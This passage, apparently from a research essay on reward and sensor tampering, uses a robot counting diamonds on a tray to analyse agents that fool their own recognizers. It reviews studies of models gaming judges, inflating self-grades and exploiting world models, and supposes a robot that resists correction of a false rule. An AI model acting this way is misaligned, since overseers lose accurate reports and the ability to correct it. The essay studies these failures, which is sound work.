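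An agent that expects its later self to plan with the new model may try to prevent such changes, including useful training. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another agent, which plans as if it would use its present model to choose all its later actions. This agent has no reason to influence its future model, as long as its reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

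Even then, they conclude, belief-based rewards prevent tampering only if the reward function can correctly determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may find belief states that the function scores incorrectly. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, which has to come from the agent's history. In the gridworld with pictures of diamonds taped to the lens, the history is sufficient because the agent starts with a clear view and can later remove the pictures.

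A fixed schema settles the format, because the probabilities for *N* are always in the same place, but it doesn't determine how the score is calculated from them.

### Three real diamonds, six counted

Suppose the tray holds 10 stones, each with a 0.3 probability of being a diamond. The robot can't make any more, but it can choose how to inspect these. The programmer wants the score to be a whole number, so she adds a rule that a stone counts as a diamond once its probability reaches 0.5. The robot remembers everything and updates its beliefs perfectly.

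If the robot doesn't inspect the stones, none of them counts. If it inspects them fully, it identifies every diamond, and the expected count is 3. But suppose it can choose a lenient test that passes every diamond and also three sevenths of the fakes. The probability that a stone passes is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and the probability that a stone is a diamond, given that it passed, is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Every stone that passes just reaches the threshold. On average six stones count, although only three are diamonds.

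All of the robot's beliefs are justified. It gives each of the six stones a probability of 0.5 and each of the four rejected stones a probability of 0, so its estimate of the number of diamonds is still 3. The gain comes entirely from rounding. A stone at 0.5 counts as a whole diamond, while a stone whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0 doesn't lower the count, because it wasn't counted before.

The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report the result honestly. The best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that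 the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the mathematics to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople. Applying it to stones on a tray extends their work to a case where both roles are in one robot. The part that chooses the test corresponds to the prosecutor, and the rule that counts the stones corresponds to the judge.

Three sevenths is the highest pass rate for fakes at which stones that pass still count. If four sevenths of the fakes passed, a stone that passed would have only about a 0.43 probability of being genuine, and nothing would count. A stricter threshold narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For a threshold *t* above 0.3, the largest expected count is 10 × 0.3 / *t*, so a threshold of 0.9 still allows about 3.3 stones.

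With a threshold below 0.3, the robot does best by not looking. If the threshold is 0.2, all 10 stones count before any inspection, and a full inspection would reduce the expected count to 3. The robot would do better covering its lens than seeing the stones clearly, even though it would know exactly what it had done and believe nothing false.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general result explains both cases by the shape of the payoff as a function of belief. If the curve bends upward, full information is best, and if it bends downward, no information is best. A threshold makes the payoff jump, which can favor partial information. If the payoff is a straight line, information doesn't change its average. The estimate of *N* is a straight line because it adds up the probabilities, so the lenient test, the full inspection and no inspection all score 3.

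A system can have thresholds that nobody intended as part of the goal, such as SYMBOLIZER's all-or-nothing probabilities. Such rounding creates the gap only if the planner also scores its future beliefs and can choose what evidence it will see.

### When is seeing more better?

An ideal agent that scores the world itself never does worse, on average, for having more information, as long as the information is free. Decision theorists say that the value of information is nonnegative. Without the image, the agent has to choose one action for every case. With the image, it can choose the best action for each image, and it can still ignore the image and do what it would have done blind. If U(*a*, *o*) is the expected score of action *a* given image *o*, then

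Σₒ P(*o*) × maxₐ U(*a*, *o*) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(*o*) × U(*a*, *o*).

Suppose the diamond-making machine has two settings, and the right one depends on which of two equally likely raw materials the robot has. The robot can identify the material only by looking. The right setting produces two diamonds and the wrong one produces none, so a robot that looks makes two, while a blind robot makes one on average.

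If both settings suit both materials, looking has zero value. The same is true in Hibbard's world without random slips once the agent has learned the world's rules and state. The theorem guarantees only that information does no harm, so any small benefit of covering the lens, such as keeping dust off it, could then be enough to make the agent cover it.

The theorem is about a single agent that both sees and acts. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which those roles belong to different parties. A human and an AI assistant pursue the same goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is, and each may see things that the other can't. An action by the assistant counts as observation interference if another action would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but give the human a strictly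 more informative view. The paper proves that in some of these games, every optimal pair of strategies includes interference.

In their example, the human wants to install a version of CUDA, a software package, and sees a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system. It cannot send messages, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that any version the human chooses will work.

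Something similar could happen at the tray. A buyer watches through the camera and chooses one of 10 stones, three of which are diamonds. The robot has tested the stones but can communicate with the buyer only by sticking paper over parts of the lens. If it covers the seven fakes, the buyer's chance of choosing a diamond rises from 30 percent to 100 percent. The robot interferes because it knows which stones are diamonds but the buyer makes the choice. If the robot were choosing for itself, it would have no reason to cover anything.

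The need disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it has a free and unlimited channel for telling the human what it knows. In either case, Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies avoids interference. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because communication takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

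Human error can also make a less informative view better, even when the assistant has no private knowledge. Emmons and colleagues consider a person who usually chooses the better of two options but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. The person must pick one of two settings for a command, where the worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4. With their formula for human error, the person earns about 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The person does worse with the manual because it sometimes shows that the settings are close in value, which makes a mistake more likely.

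Whether hiding something takes information away also depends on what the human knows about the assistant's strategy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn which versions are compatible from the shortened list, but not from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference a second time, for whole strategies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without it. By this definition, covering the seven fakes with a sheet of paper is harmless if the buyer knows the robot's strategy. Covering the lens with a picture of 10 diamonds regardless of what is on the tray is still interference, because the buyer would see the same image every time and learn nothing about the stones.

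## What happens when the recognizer or the world model is wrong?

A robot that scores plans by its current forecast of *N* leaves the lens alone because its world model correctly predicts that putting a sticker on it makes no diamonds. With a faulty model, the same robot may cover the lens because it expects that to produce diamonds. This can happen if the schema has no variable for pictures and fakes, if the model learned its rules from the recognizer's readings, or if the recognizer misreads images unlike those in its training data.

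### No variable for a covered lens

Suppose the schema contains only *N*, and the sensor model assumes that the camera always shows the tray. A sticker showing 10 diamonds then blows onto the lens. Before looking, the robot gave a delivery of 10 diamonds a probability of 1 in 10,000. But under the sensor model, any other value of *N* would have produced a different image, so Bayes' rule makes the robot certain that *N* = 10.

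The camera, recognizer and image stay the same, but we now add a variable for whether a picture covers the lens and give that accident a probability of 1 percent. Two explanations fit the image, and the covered lens was about 100 times as likely beforehand as the delivery. The robot now gives the delivery a probability of about 1 percent, so it estimates that there are 0.1 diamonds on the tray.

Decoys cause the same trouble. If diamonds are the only stones in the schema, the robot can only record a piece of glass that looks like a diamond as a diamond.

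A missing variable doesn't by itself make the robot choose STICKER. If STICKER changes nothing on the tray under the rules, its forecast is 0 and the robot chooses MAKE. An accidental sticker still makes the robot conclude that the tray is full and stop working. It also leaves a false entry in the robot's log, which matters if the robot learns from that log.

### When the rules come from the readings

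Some planners learn from experience what their actions do. In the system that Athalye and colleagues tested on Spot, the rules learned for each skill depend on a vision-language model's readings. If a skill only made an object look as if it were inside a container, the system could wrongly learn that the skill puts objects inside containers.

Suppose the robot at the tray tries STICKER once while exploring, and logs a reading of 0 before the action and 10 after. A learning program searches for the rule that best fits the log, and without a variable for the lens, the obvious candidate is "STICKER adds 10 diamonds". The forecast is now 10 for STICKER and 2 for MAKE. The robot still scores actions by its present forecast of *N*, but STICKER now scores higher. The average of its future estimates for STICKER still equals its forecast, as probability theory requires, but both are wrong by 10 diamonds.

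Further experience strengthens the error. Suppose the robot starts with a 5 percent probability that a sticker produces diamonds, held as firmly as if it had seen about one success in 20 trials. After *k* more stickers, each followed by a reading of 10, the probability is (1 + *k*) / (20 + *k*). Four stickers raise it to 21 percent, and 20 stickers raise it to more than 50 percent. An engineer who checked the model against new log entries would not find the error, because the model predicts every reading correctly.

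Hand-written rules, like those of Andreoni and colleagues, prevent this particular mistake, because nobody would write that stickers produce diamonds.

### Images unlike the training data

The recognizer can fail even if the schema and the rules are right. To interpret an image exactly, a program would have to consider every combination of stones, lighting and lens that could have produced it, and weigh each by its probability. A neural network instead uses a quick approximation learned from examples. This approximation may be poor for images unlike those examples, such as the images of fumbled grasps that confused the recognizer in STRIPS-WM.

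Suppose the schema has a separate entry for glass, and the rules correctly exclude turning glass into diamond with a lamp. But the recognizer mistakes glass for diamond when a lamp lights it from a low angle. A planner that starts from a correct reading and follows the rules has no reason to switch the lamp on. It gains a reason if it scores the recognizer's output on predicted images. It also gains one if it relearns its rules from new readings, because "LAMP turns glass into diamond" will then fit the log.

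A schema does rule out some errors of this type. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes an agent that played Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, its designers rewarded it for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent instead stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent told only that flowers were present would not have had this problem, but it might have found other ways to generate novelty within the simpler description.

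### How wrong does the model have to be?

The robot can choose STICKER even if it thinks stickers probably don't produce diamonds. If its model gives probability *p* to the sticker making 10 diamonds and the rest to it making none, the forecast for STICKER is 10*p*. The forecast for MAKE is 2, so the robot chooses STICKER when *p* exceeds 0.2. At *p* = 0.3, it covers the lens despite a 70% probability, under its own model, that the sticker makes no diamonds.

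The threshold was the same in the example of the sticker that might fall off, but there *p* was the actual probability of a high reading. Here *p* is the robot's confidence in a false rule, and the tray stays empty whatever the value of *p*.

The threshold is MAKE's yield divided by the yield the model wrongly expects from the trick. The tray helps a little because it holds only 10 stones, which limits that expected yield. If the schema allowed 1,000, a picture of 1,000 diamonds would beat MAKE at any probability above 0.2 percent.

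An uncertain robot may do better to run a test first. Suppose it works for 10 rounds, someone empties the tray after each, and a one-round test would settle whether stickers make diamonds. If *p* is the probability that they do, the robot expects 100*p* diamonds from using stickers without a test, or 20 from honest work. If it tests first, it has nine rounds left and will get 10 diamonds in each if stickers work or 2 in each if they don't, for an expected total of 18 + 72*p*. Testing gives the highest expected total when *p* is between about 3 and 64 percent. Above that range, the robot does better to use stickers in all 10 rounds. The test also has to work without the covered camera, which would show 10 diamonds either way.

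### Why more search finds more errors

So far the robot has had one trick to misjudge. Suppose it can think of 50, using stickers, mirrors, lamps, glass and so on, none of which makes a diamond. For each trick, there is a 5 percent chance that the model errs badly enough to rate it above MAKE. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The robot will choose a trick if the model misjudges even one, because the planner carries out the plan with the highest forecast. A model that judges 95 percent of tricks correctly therefore leads the robot to choose a trick 92 percent of the time. The table shows how the risk changes with the number of tricks and the accuracy of the model.

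| Tricks considered | 5% chance of misjudging each | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Cutting the model's error rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the risk that it misjudges at least one of 50 tricks from 92 percent to 5 percent. If the planner then searches through 1,000 tricks, the risk rises to 63 percent.

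Independence is a strong assumption. If all 50 tricks depend on the same missing variable, the model may misjudge all of them or none, and the overall risk stays at 5 percent. Real errors are probably partly correlated. The calculation also leaves out errors about honest plans. If the model overrates those too, the robot may choose an honest plan that produces less than predicted instead of a trick.

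*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, an online forum post, illustrates the effect of search with two chess programs that each estimate a small advantage for themselves. Each program steers toward positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions that the two programs rate differently. A single planner's search can likewise find a plan that works only in its model. As a partial remedy, the post suggests including the search itself in the model, so that the agent can allow for errors that the search is likely to select.

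### Fireballs that never came

In the best-known experiment on this problem, described in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task.

Training began with 10,000 recorded games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. A very small controller then learned to play using only these predictions.

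In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that, in some games, stopped the imagined monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. No such moves exist in the real game. The controller could also read the internal state of the prediction network, so it had more to exploit than a player who sees only the screen.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the randomness of the predictions, using a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each temperature and compared its average survival time in the model with its average in the real game.

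| Temperature | Survival in the learned model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers that did best in the model. At 0.10, however, the controller didn't need to find a trick, because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, and almost any behavior earned a perfect score. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that search can find a flaw in the model. More randomness made such flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

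### Policies that fooled their judges

Other experiments kept the environment the same but had a person or a neural network judge success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth.

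Dharna and colleagues explain that the human teachers had watched from only one viewpoint. More labels from that viewpoint would have repeated the mistake, so the network could have predicted the teachers' judgments perfectly and still rewarded the false grasp. The white lines worked because they gave the teachers new information.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) examines a way of judging success that takes less work to set up. The user supplies examples of success, and a classifier learns to tell them apart from situations that a robot reached by acting at random. The robot then trains with the classifier's output as its reward. This method has a weakness because a trained robot reaches situations that random actions never produce, and the classifier has no examples of failure there.

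Their remedy is to keep retraining the classifier, using situations that the current robot reaches as new negative examples. If the robot finds a situation that the classifier mistakes for success, that situation soon becomes a negative example. The robot's real successes become negatives too, but the user's positive examples include similar situations, so the classifier doesn't learn to reject real successes outright.

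In one test, a simulated four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal. With a fixed classifier, it finished 2.7 metres away on average when the task was to be at the goal at every step, and 3.9 metres away, farther than it had started, when being there once was enough. When the classifier was retrained, the robot finished about 0.6 metres away in both versions.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used the method on a real robot arm. They gave the system 80 images of success for each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. They also let it query a person 25 to 75 times per task about whether an image showed success.

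| Source of the reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Visited situations added as negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions to a person | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues asked about the images that the classifier rated most likely to show success. They found that the common approach of asking about the images that leave a classifier most uncertain worked poorly. A robot that seeks high ratings will exploit false positives, which can only be among the highly rated images.

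A success rate of zero doesn't prove that a robot fooled its classifier, because the classifier may have given it too little guidance. In a simulated door-opening task from the same paper, a robot rewarded only for actual success, with no credit for partial progress, failed about as often as one trained with the fixed classifier. The gains from retraining could therefore come partly from better guidance. Fu and colleagues saw this effect directly when training with their retrained classifier worked better than training with the true success signal in two of three tasks.

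### The right skill on the wrong drawer

Many robot researchers now use large vision-language models to judge how well robots perform tasks. These models can assess tasks they have never seen, but they still make basic mistakes. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to another robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. During training, such errors reward unfinished tasks and discourage finished ones.

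Asking for a yes-or-no judgment can add to the problem. *VLAW* (2026) improves a robot policy and a learned world model together, using a vision-language model to judge which runs succeeded. The judge passed too many failed runs when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting a run as a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives. That result applies to a given set of runs, and a robot trained against the stricter judge could still find failures that score above 0.8.

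Frequent false positives can prevent learning. In an experiment from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained only on yes-or-no judgments from a vision-language model. The model's rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is harder to notice. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then trained the arm further with one of several judges, including Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of a run. For comparison, they trained it on the true outcome from the simulator. Before this further training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2 percent of runs and only the wrong one in 14.1 percent.

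| Judge | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's true outcome | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of runs after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0 percent after training on the true outcome. Success rose in both cases, so someone who watched only the success rate would have thought Robometer was working.

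Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scores the success higher about 85 percent of the time. But in most failures the robot accomplished very little, which makes them easy to tell from successes. For failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, the figure falls to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training rewards high scores but penalizes large departures from the robot's original behavior. The share of each outcome changes as follows:

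new share = old share × (average of *e*^(*λr*) for that outcome) / (average of *e*^(*λr*) over all runs)

Here *r* is the judge's score for a run, and *λ* is the strength of the optimization. When *λ* is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs, even if it scores lower than success. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every run scored exactly the average for its outcome, *λ* = 2 would raise successes from 17 to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 23 percent. Training actually raised them to about 27 and 25 percent.

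When *λ* is large, the highest scores matter most. In another version of the experiment, the robot could choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which shaped its movements. When one optimization method concentrated on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

Because the formula needs only the robot's runs from before training, Luo and colleagues could use it to predict which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. A successful prediction made before training is stronger evidence for the explanation than a formula fitted afterwards.

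None of these robots used a planner with a fixed schema, so the evidence about such planners is indirect. Trials by Athalye and colleagues and by Ajith and Chamzas showed that such planners do misread objects, but in the failures those researchers describe, the misreading spoiled a plan that the robot had chosen for other reasons. In the drawer experiments, by contrast, the judge's errors made the mistaken behavior more common.

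### Language models that grade themselves

The recognizer and the agent can also be the same network. Africa and Ting, who proved that tampering is always the best choice under certain conditions, tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarized news articles. In one setup, each model graded its own answer between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward depended on the correct answer or a reference summary.

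When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95, but the measured quality of the summaries stayed at only about 0.05. With external rewards, quality was about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer whether an answer is right.

The incentive caused only part of the inflation, because the models were already overconfident. On summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.55 when they had no effect on the reward and by about 0.92 when they set it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models came to believe their grades, since training would reward a high grade either way. In the tray example, the experiment is closer to a robot that overwrites its reading than to one with a mistaken forecast.

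### Does a fooled agent stay capable?

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues argue that a planner has no incentive to tamper with its own beliefs, yet they acknowledge that agents exploit errors in their world models. They explain this by distinguishing two agents. The first is the whole system, which uses its world model and search procedure to bring about real outcomes. The second is the search procedure alone. Its environment is the world model, so it can have an incentive to exploit the model's errors. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the controller was the search procedure and the imagined game was its environment.

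They also suggest that this failure may be less dangerous than other forms of tampering because it "will usually render the agent ineffective". An agent whose plans work only in its imagination is unlikely to take over real resources, whereas one that tampers with its reward may remain fully competent.

The Doom controllers fit this description, since the ones with nearly perfect imagined scores played worse than chance. The robot in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* also fits, although the error there was in the judge rather than in a world model. A robot at the tray that applies one sticker and then rests is also ineffective.

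Errors like those in the Doom model are also easy to discover. The model predicts that no fireball will come, and the next real image shows one. Ha and Schmidhuber propose repeating the process, with the controller playing the real game and the model learning from the new recordings. Each round exposes some of the false predictions that the controller relies on.

This correction does not work for the sticker, because the model predicts a reading of 10 and the reading is 10. Running the robot in the real world and retraining the model on the results only confirms the false rule, since the same recognizer produces both the readings the model learns to predict and the readings used to check its predictions.

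An agent can also be wrong about one thing and right about nearly everything else. The robots trained with Robometer became better at opening drawers, including the one they were supposed to open. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right. In both cases, the false success required much the same skill as the real one, or did not prevent it, so training could improve both the skill and the deception.

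Suppose the robot looks after 20 trays, each with its own camera, and has time for one action at each. Its model is accurate except for the rule that a sticker over the lens adds 10 diamonds. The robot could produce 40 diamonds, but it forecasts 200 from stickers. Because the rest of its model is accurate, it reaches every tray, avoids the forklift and fetches more paper when it runs out, so it covers all 20 lenses and produces no diamonds.

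The robot may also learn from the log that peeling off a sticker destroys 10 diamonds, since the reading drops from 10 to 0. It would then see a person who comes to clean the lenses as a thief. If the robot would protect real diamonds from theft, it has the same reason to protect the stickers. The reassurance from Everitt and colleagues therefore depends on the model's errors being widespread enough to make the agent clumsy. An agent with a single false rule can still be skilled enough to pursue the wrong result.

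Such a robot might even turn down a correction. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* notes that an agent judges a proposed change to its model using its current model. Suppose a tray is emptied after each of five rounds, and the robot can have its false rule corrected beforehand without losing a round. It predicts that if corrected, it would choose MAKE and produce 10 diamonds in total. If left uncorrected, it would use stickers and, according to its current model, produce 50. It therefore keeps the false rule. Everitt and colleagues designed an agent that plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. That agent would predict 50 diamonds either way, so it would have no reason to resist the correction.

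## Does the variable called "diamond" refer to diamonds or to their appearance?

The planner uses the number that the recognizer supplies for *N*, and the recognizer learned from examples how to produce that number. Every calculation so far has assumed that *N* is the number of diamonds on the tray because the designer named it that, but the planner doesn't use the name. A robot can therefore reason correctly from its rules, score its present forecast of *N*, and still collect the wrong stones if its *N* tracks something other than diamonds.

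*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network recognizes concepts and hand-written rules reason about them. A programmer who wants such a system to add two handwritten digits would naturally write ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A network trained only on the sums may use the left digit's symbols for the right digit and vice versa. The sums are still correct, so the training results don't reveal the switch.

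### From the stone to the label

To train the recognizer, the designer puts stones on the tray, and a person looks at the camera image and types the number of diamonds. That typed label comes at the end of a causal chain:

diamonds on the tray → light from the tray → camera image → the person's judgment → typed label

The recognizer branches off at the image, and training adjusts it until its reading matches the label.

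If the training fakes are easy to spot, the lens is clear and the person makes no mistakes, then in every example the number of diamonds equals the number that the light suggests, the number in the image and the number in the file. A learning program that looks for the quantity behind the labels could settle on any of these four numbers and make no errors.

The robot's own actions can later make these quantities differ. Suppose it has two more options besides MAKE and STICKER. GLASS puts 10 glass stones on the tray that are good enough to fool both the camera and the person. TYPE writes a 10 into the label file.

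| What the robot maximizes | MAKE | GLASS | STICKER | TYPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds on the tray | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamonds that the light from the tray suggests | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamonds in the camera image | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The number in the label file | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With each step along the chain, one more trick beats MAKE. All four rows give the same result for MAKE, so a robot that has seen only honest work could have learned any of them.

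### The strawberry and the button

When the labels contain mistakes, some links fit better than others. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a hypothetical machine whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person, User1, places objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, watches and presses a button when they see a strawberry there. After training, the machine can make its own objects. Like the machine that had to put an apricot on a plate, it could make a plastic fake or take over the button.

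Now suppose that User2 slips on a banana peel during training and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory about strawberries can't explain that label, and neither can a theory about User2's beliefs, but a theory about the button can, by accounting for banana peels on the control-room floor. Similarly, if some fakes fooled User2 in training, a theory about what User2 believes is a strawberry predicts the labels better than a theory about strawberries.

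A theory that extends to the button press loses nothing by doing so, because it already includes any feature of a strawberry that leads User2 to press the button. A theory that stops at the strawberry can't include what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky concludes that, for a learner that understands enough of the world, the best-fitting theory will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

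The size of the effect depends on the number of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 training images each show one stone, and the person mistakes 10 glass stones with an unusual cut for diamonds. Under the hypothesis that the label records whether the stone is a diamond, with random errors in 1 percent of cases, the actual labels have a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 2⁸¹. Under the hypothesis that the label records whether the stone looks like a diamond to this person, they have a probability of 1.

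A learner that favors simple hypotheses might halve a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit needed to state it. It would still prefer the first hypothesis if the rival needed more than 81 extra bits. With 10,000 images and the same error rate, that threshold rises to about 808 bits. More labels from the same person therefore make the learner more likely to choose the wrong hypothesis.

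A designer could forbid the learner to explain labels in terms of User2 or the button, but Arbital warns that the learner might still define strawberries by properties so complicated that they amount to a model of User2's psychology. Letting the machine experiment doesn't help either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to test whether that counts, User2 presses the button and the test comes out positive. The problem may also appear only after development, because a machine that at first understands only fruit could later come to understand User2.

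The full argument applies to a learner that can model the control room. The recognizer at the tray receives only the image, so it can't learn about banana peels, but it can learn the unusual cut because the images of all 10 stones show it.

### A test for a robot that can fool itself

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* proposes an experiment on a machine that has a causal model of its surroundings and can learn concepts at any level of that model, including its own sensor data. The machine learns a goal and pursues it, but it also has the means to fool its own senses or make fakes. It passes if it pursues the real object anyway. A fuller version adds a stand-in for User2 that makes regular mistakes, and actions that press the labeling button directly. Some of these actions could become available only after training, to imitate a machine that is gaining abilities.

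In the tray example, the robot would learn its goal from labeled images and only then gain access to GLASS, STICKER and TYPE. It would pass the test by choosing MAKE, which yields two diamonds, even though each trick could produce a false count of 10.

Two systems from earlier sections don't tamper with their sensors but wouldn't qualify. Hibbard gave the agent a description of its goal, so it never had to infer the goal from labeled examples. Andreoni and colleagues' planner can't represent a goal about images, so its choice of the real goal would prove little.

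### Learning a goal over the model's state

A designer who wants a goal about objects could keep images out of the goal. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares two ways of teaching a machine to build bridges from examples. In the first, a network learns to distinguish observations of successful bridge-building from all others, and the machine seeks observations that the network classifies as successful. The machine could get them by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designer can add negative examples that show a television in front of the camera, but can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the machine keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

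Demski calls the second approach model-utility learning. The machine first learns a model of the world with no aim except good prediction. A separate classifier then learns the goal, and its input is the state of the model, meaning the physical situation that the model infers from the observations. (Finding out what such a learned state contains is a difficulty of its own, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.)

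This has two advantages. First, if the machine finds a trick that appears in no training example, the classifier can reject it for the right reason, because the inferred situation contains no bridge. At the tray, a goal over model states could reject STICKER even if the designer never thought of stickers. Second, if the model's basic vocabulary changes, for example after a discovery in physics, the classifier can relearn the goal from the original examples as the new model describes them. A planner with a fixed schema never changes its vocabulary, so only the first advantage applies to it.

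The approach has a flaw that negative examples can't fix. The physical situation includes the labeling, so the classifier may learn that "building a bridge" means any situation that people recorded for this machine and labeled as bridge-building. Suppose the designer tries to prevent this by holding a picture of 10 diamonds in front of the camera and labeling the example "no diamonds". The hypothesis "diamonds on the tray" predicts that label, but so does the hypothesis "whatever a person labeled as diamonds", because the person didn't label this example as diamonds. No labeled example can rule out the second hypothesis, because it matches whatever label the designer gives.

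One reader asked Demski whether this is ordinary overfitting, as when a machine that learns the piano in a green room concludes that the room must be green. This case differs because the designer can repaint the room but can never vary whether labeling is present, since every training example has a label. To get around this, Demski suggests asking people about imagined cases in worlds where nobody labels anything.

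The machine may not adopt the hypothesis even if it fits perfectly. When both hypotheses fit, the choice depends on which one the learning method treats as simpler, which Demski doesn't measure. With a few labeling mistakes, "whatever a person labeled" fits better than "diamonds", and the machine will choose "diamonds" only if the learning method treats it as simpler by enough to overcome a lead like the 81 bits above.

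Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find the same pattern in several designs that learn what people want: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." An agent might correctly identify people as the source of its goal and then change them, for example with a drug that makes them easier to satisfy.

### The signal or its source

An agent that keeps receiving information about its goal can also run experiments to learn what that goal is. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent of this kind. If people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because all evidence about the goal arrives through the same signal.

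Suppose the robot at the tray doesn't know what determines its reward, which is in fact the recognizer's reading. It considers two hypotheses:

- **Distant:** the reward is the number of diamonds on the tray.
- **Near:** the reward is the number of diamonds that the camera image shows.

Both hypotheses predict a reward of 2 for MAKE, but for STICKER the distant hypothesis predicts 0 and the near one predicts 10. Because the reward passes through the camera, the robot receives 10 and discards the distant hypothesis, even though that hypothesis described exactly what the designer wanted.

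A small suspicion is enough to make the experiment worthwhile. Let the robot work for *n* rounds, with someone emptying the tray after each, and let *q* be its probability for the near hypothesis. Honest work earns 2*n*. If the robot starts with STICKER, it earns 10*n* under the near hypothesis, and 2(*n* − 1) under the distant one, because it can peel the sticker off and go back to work. The experiment is the better plan when

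*q* > 2 / (8*n* + 2).

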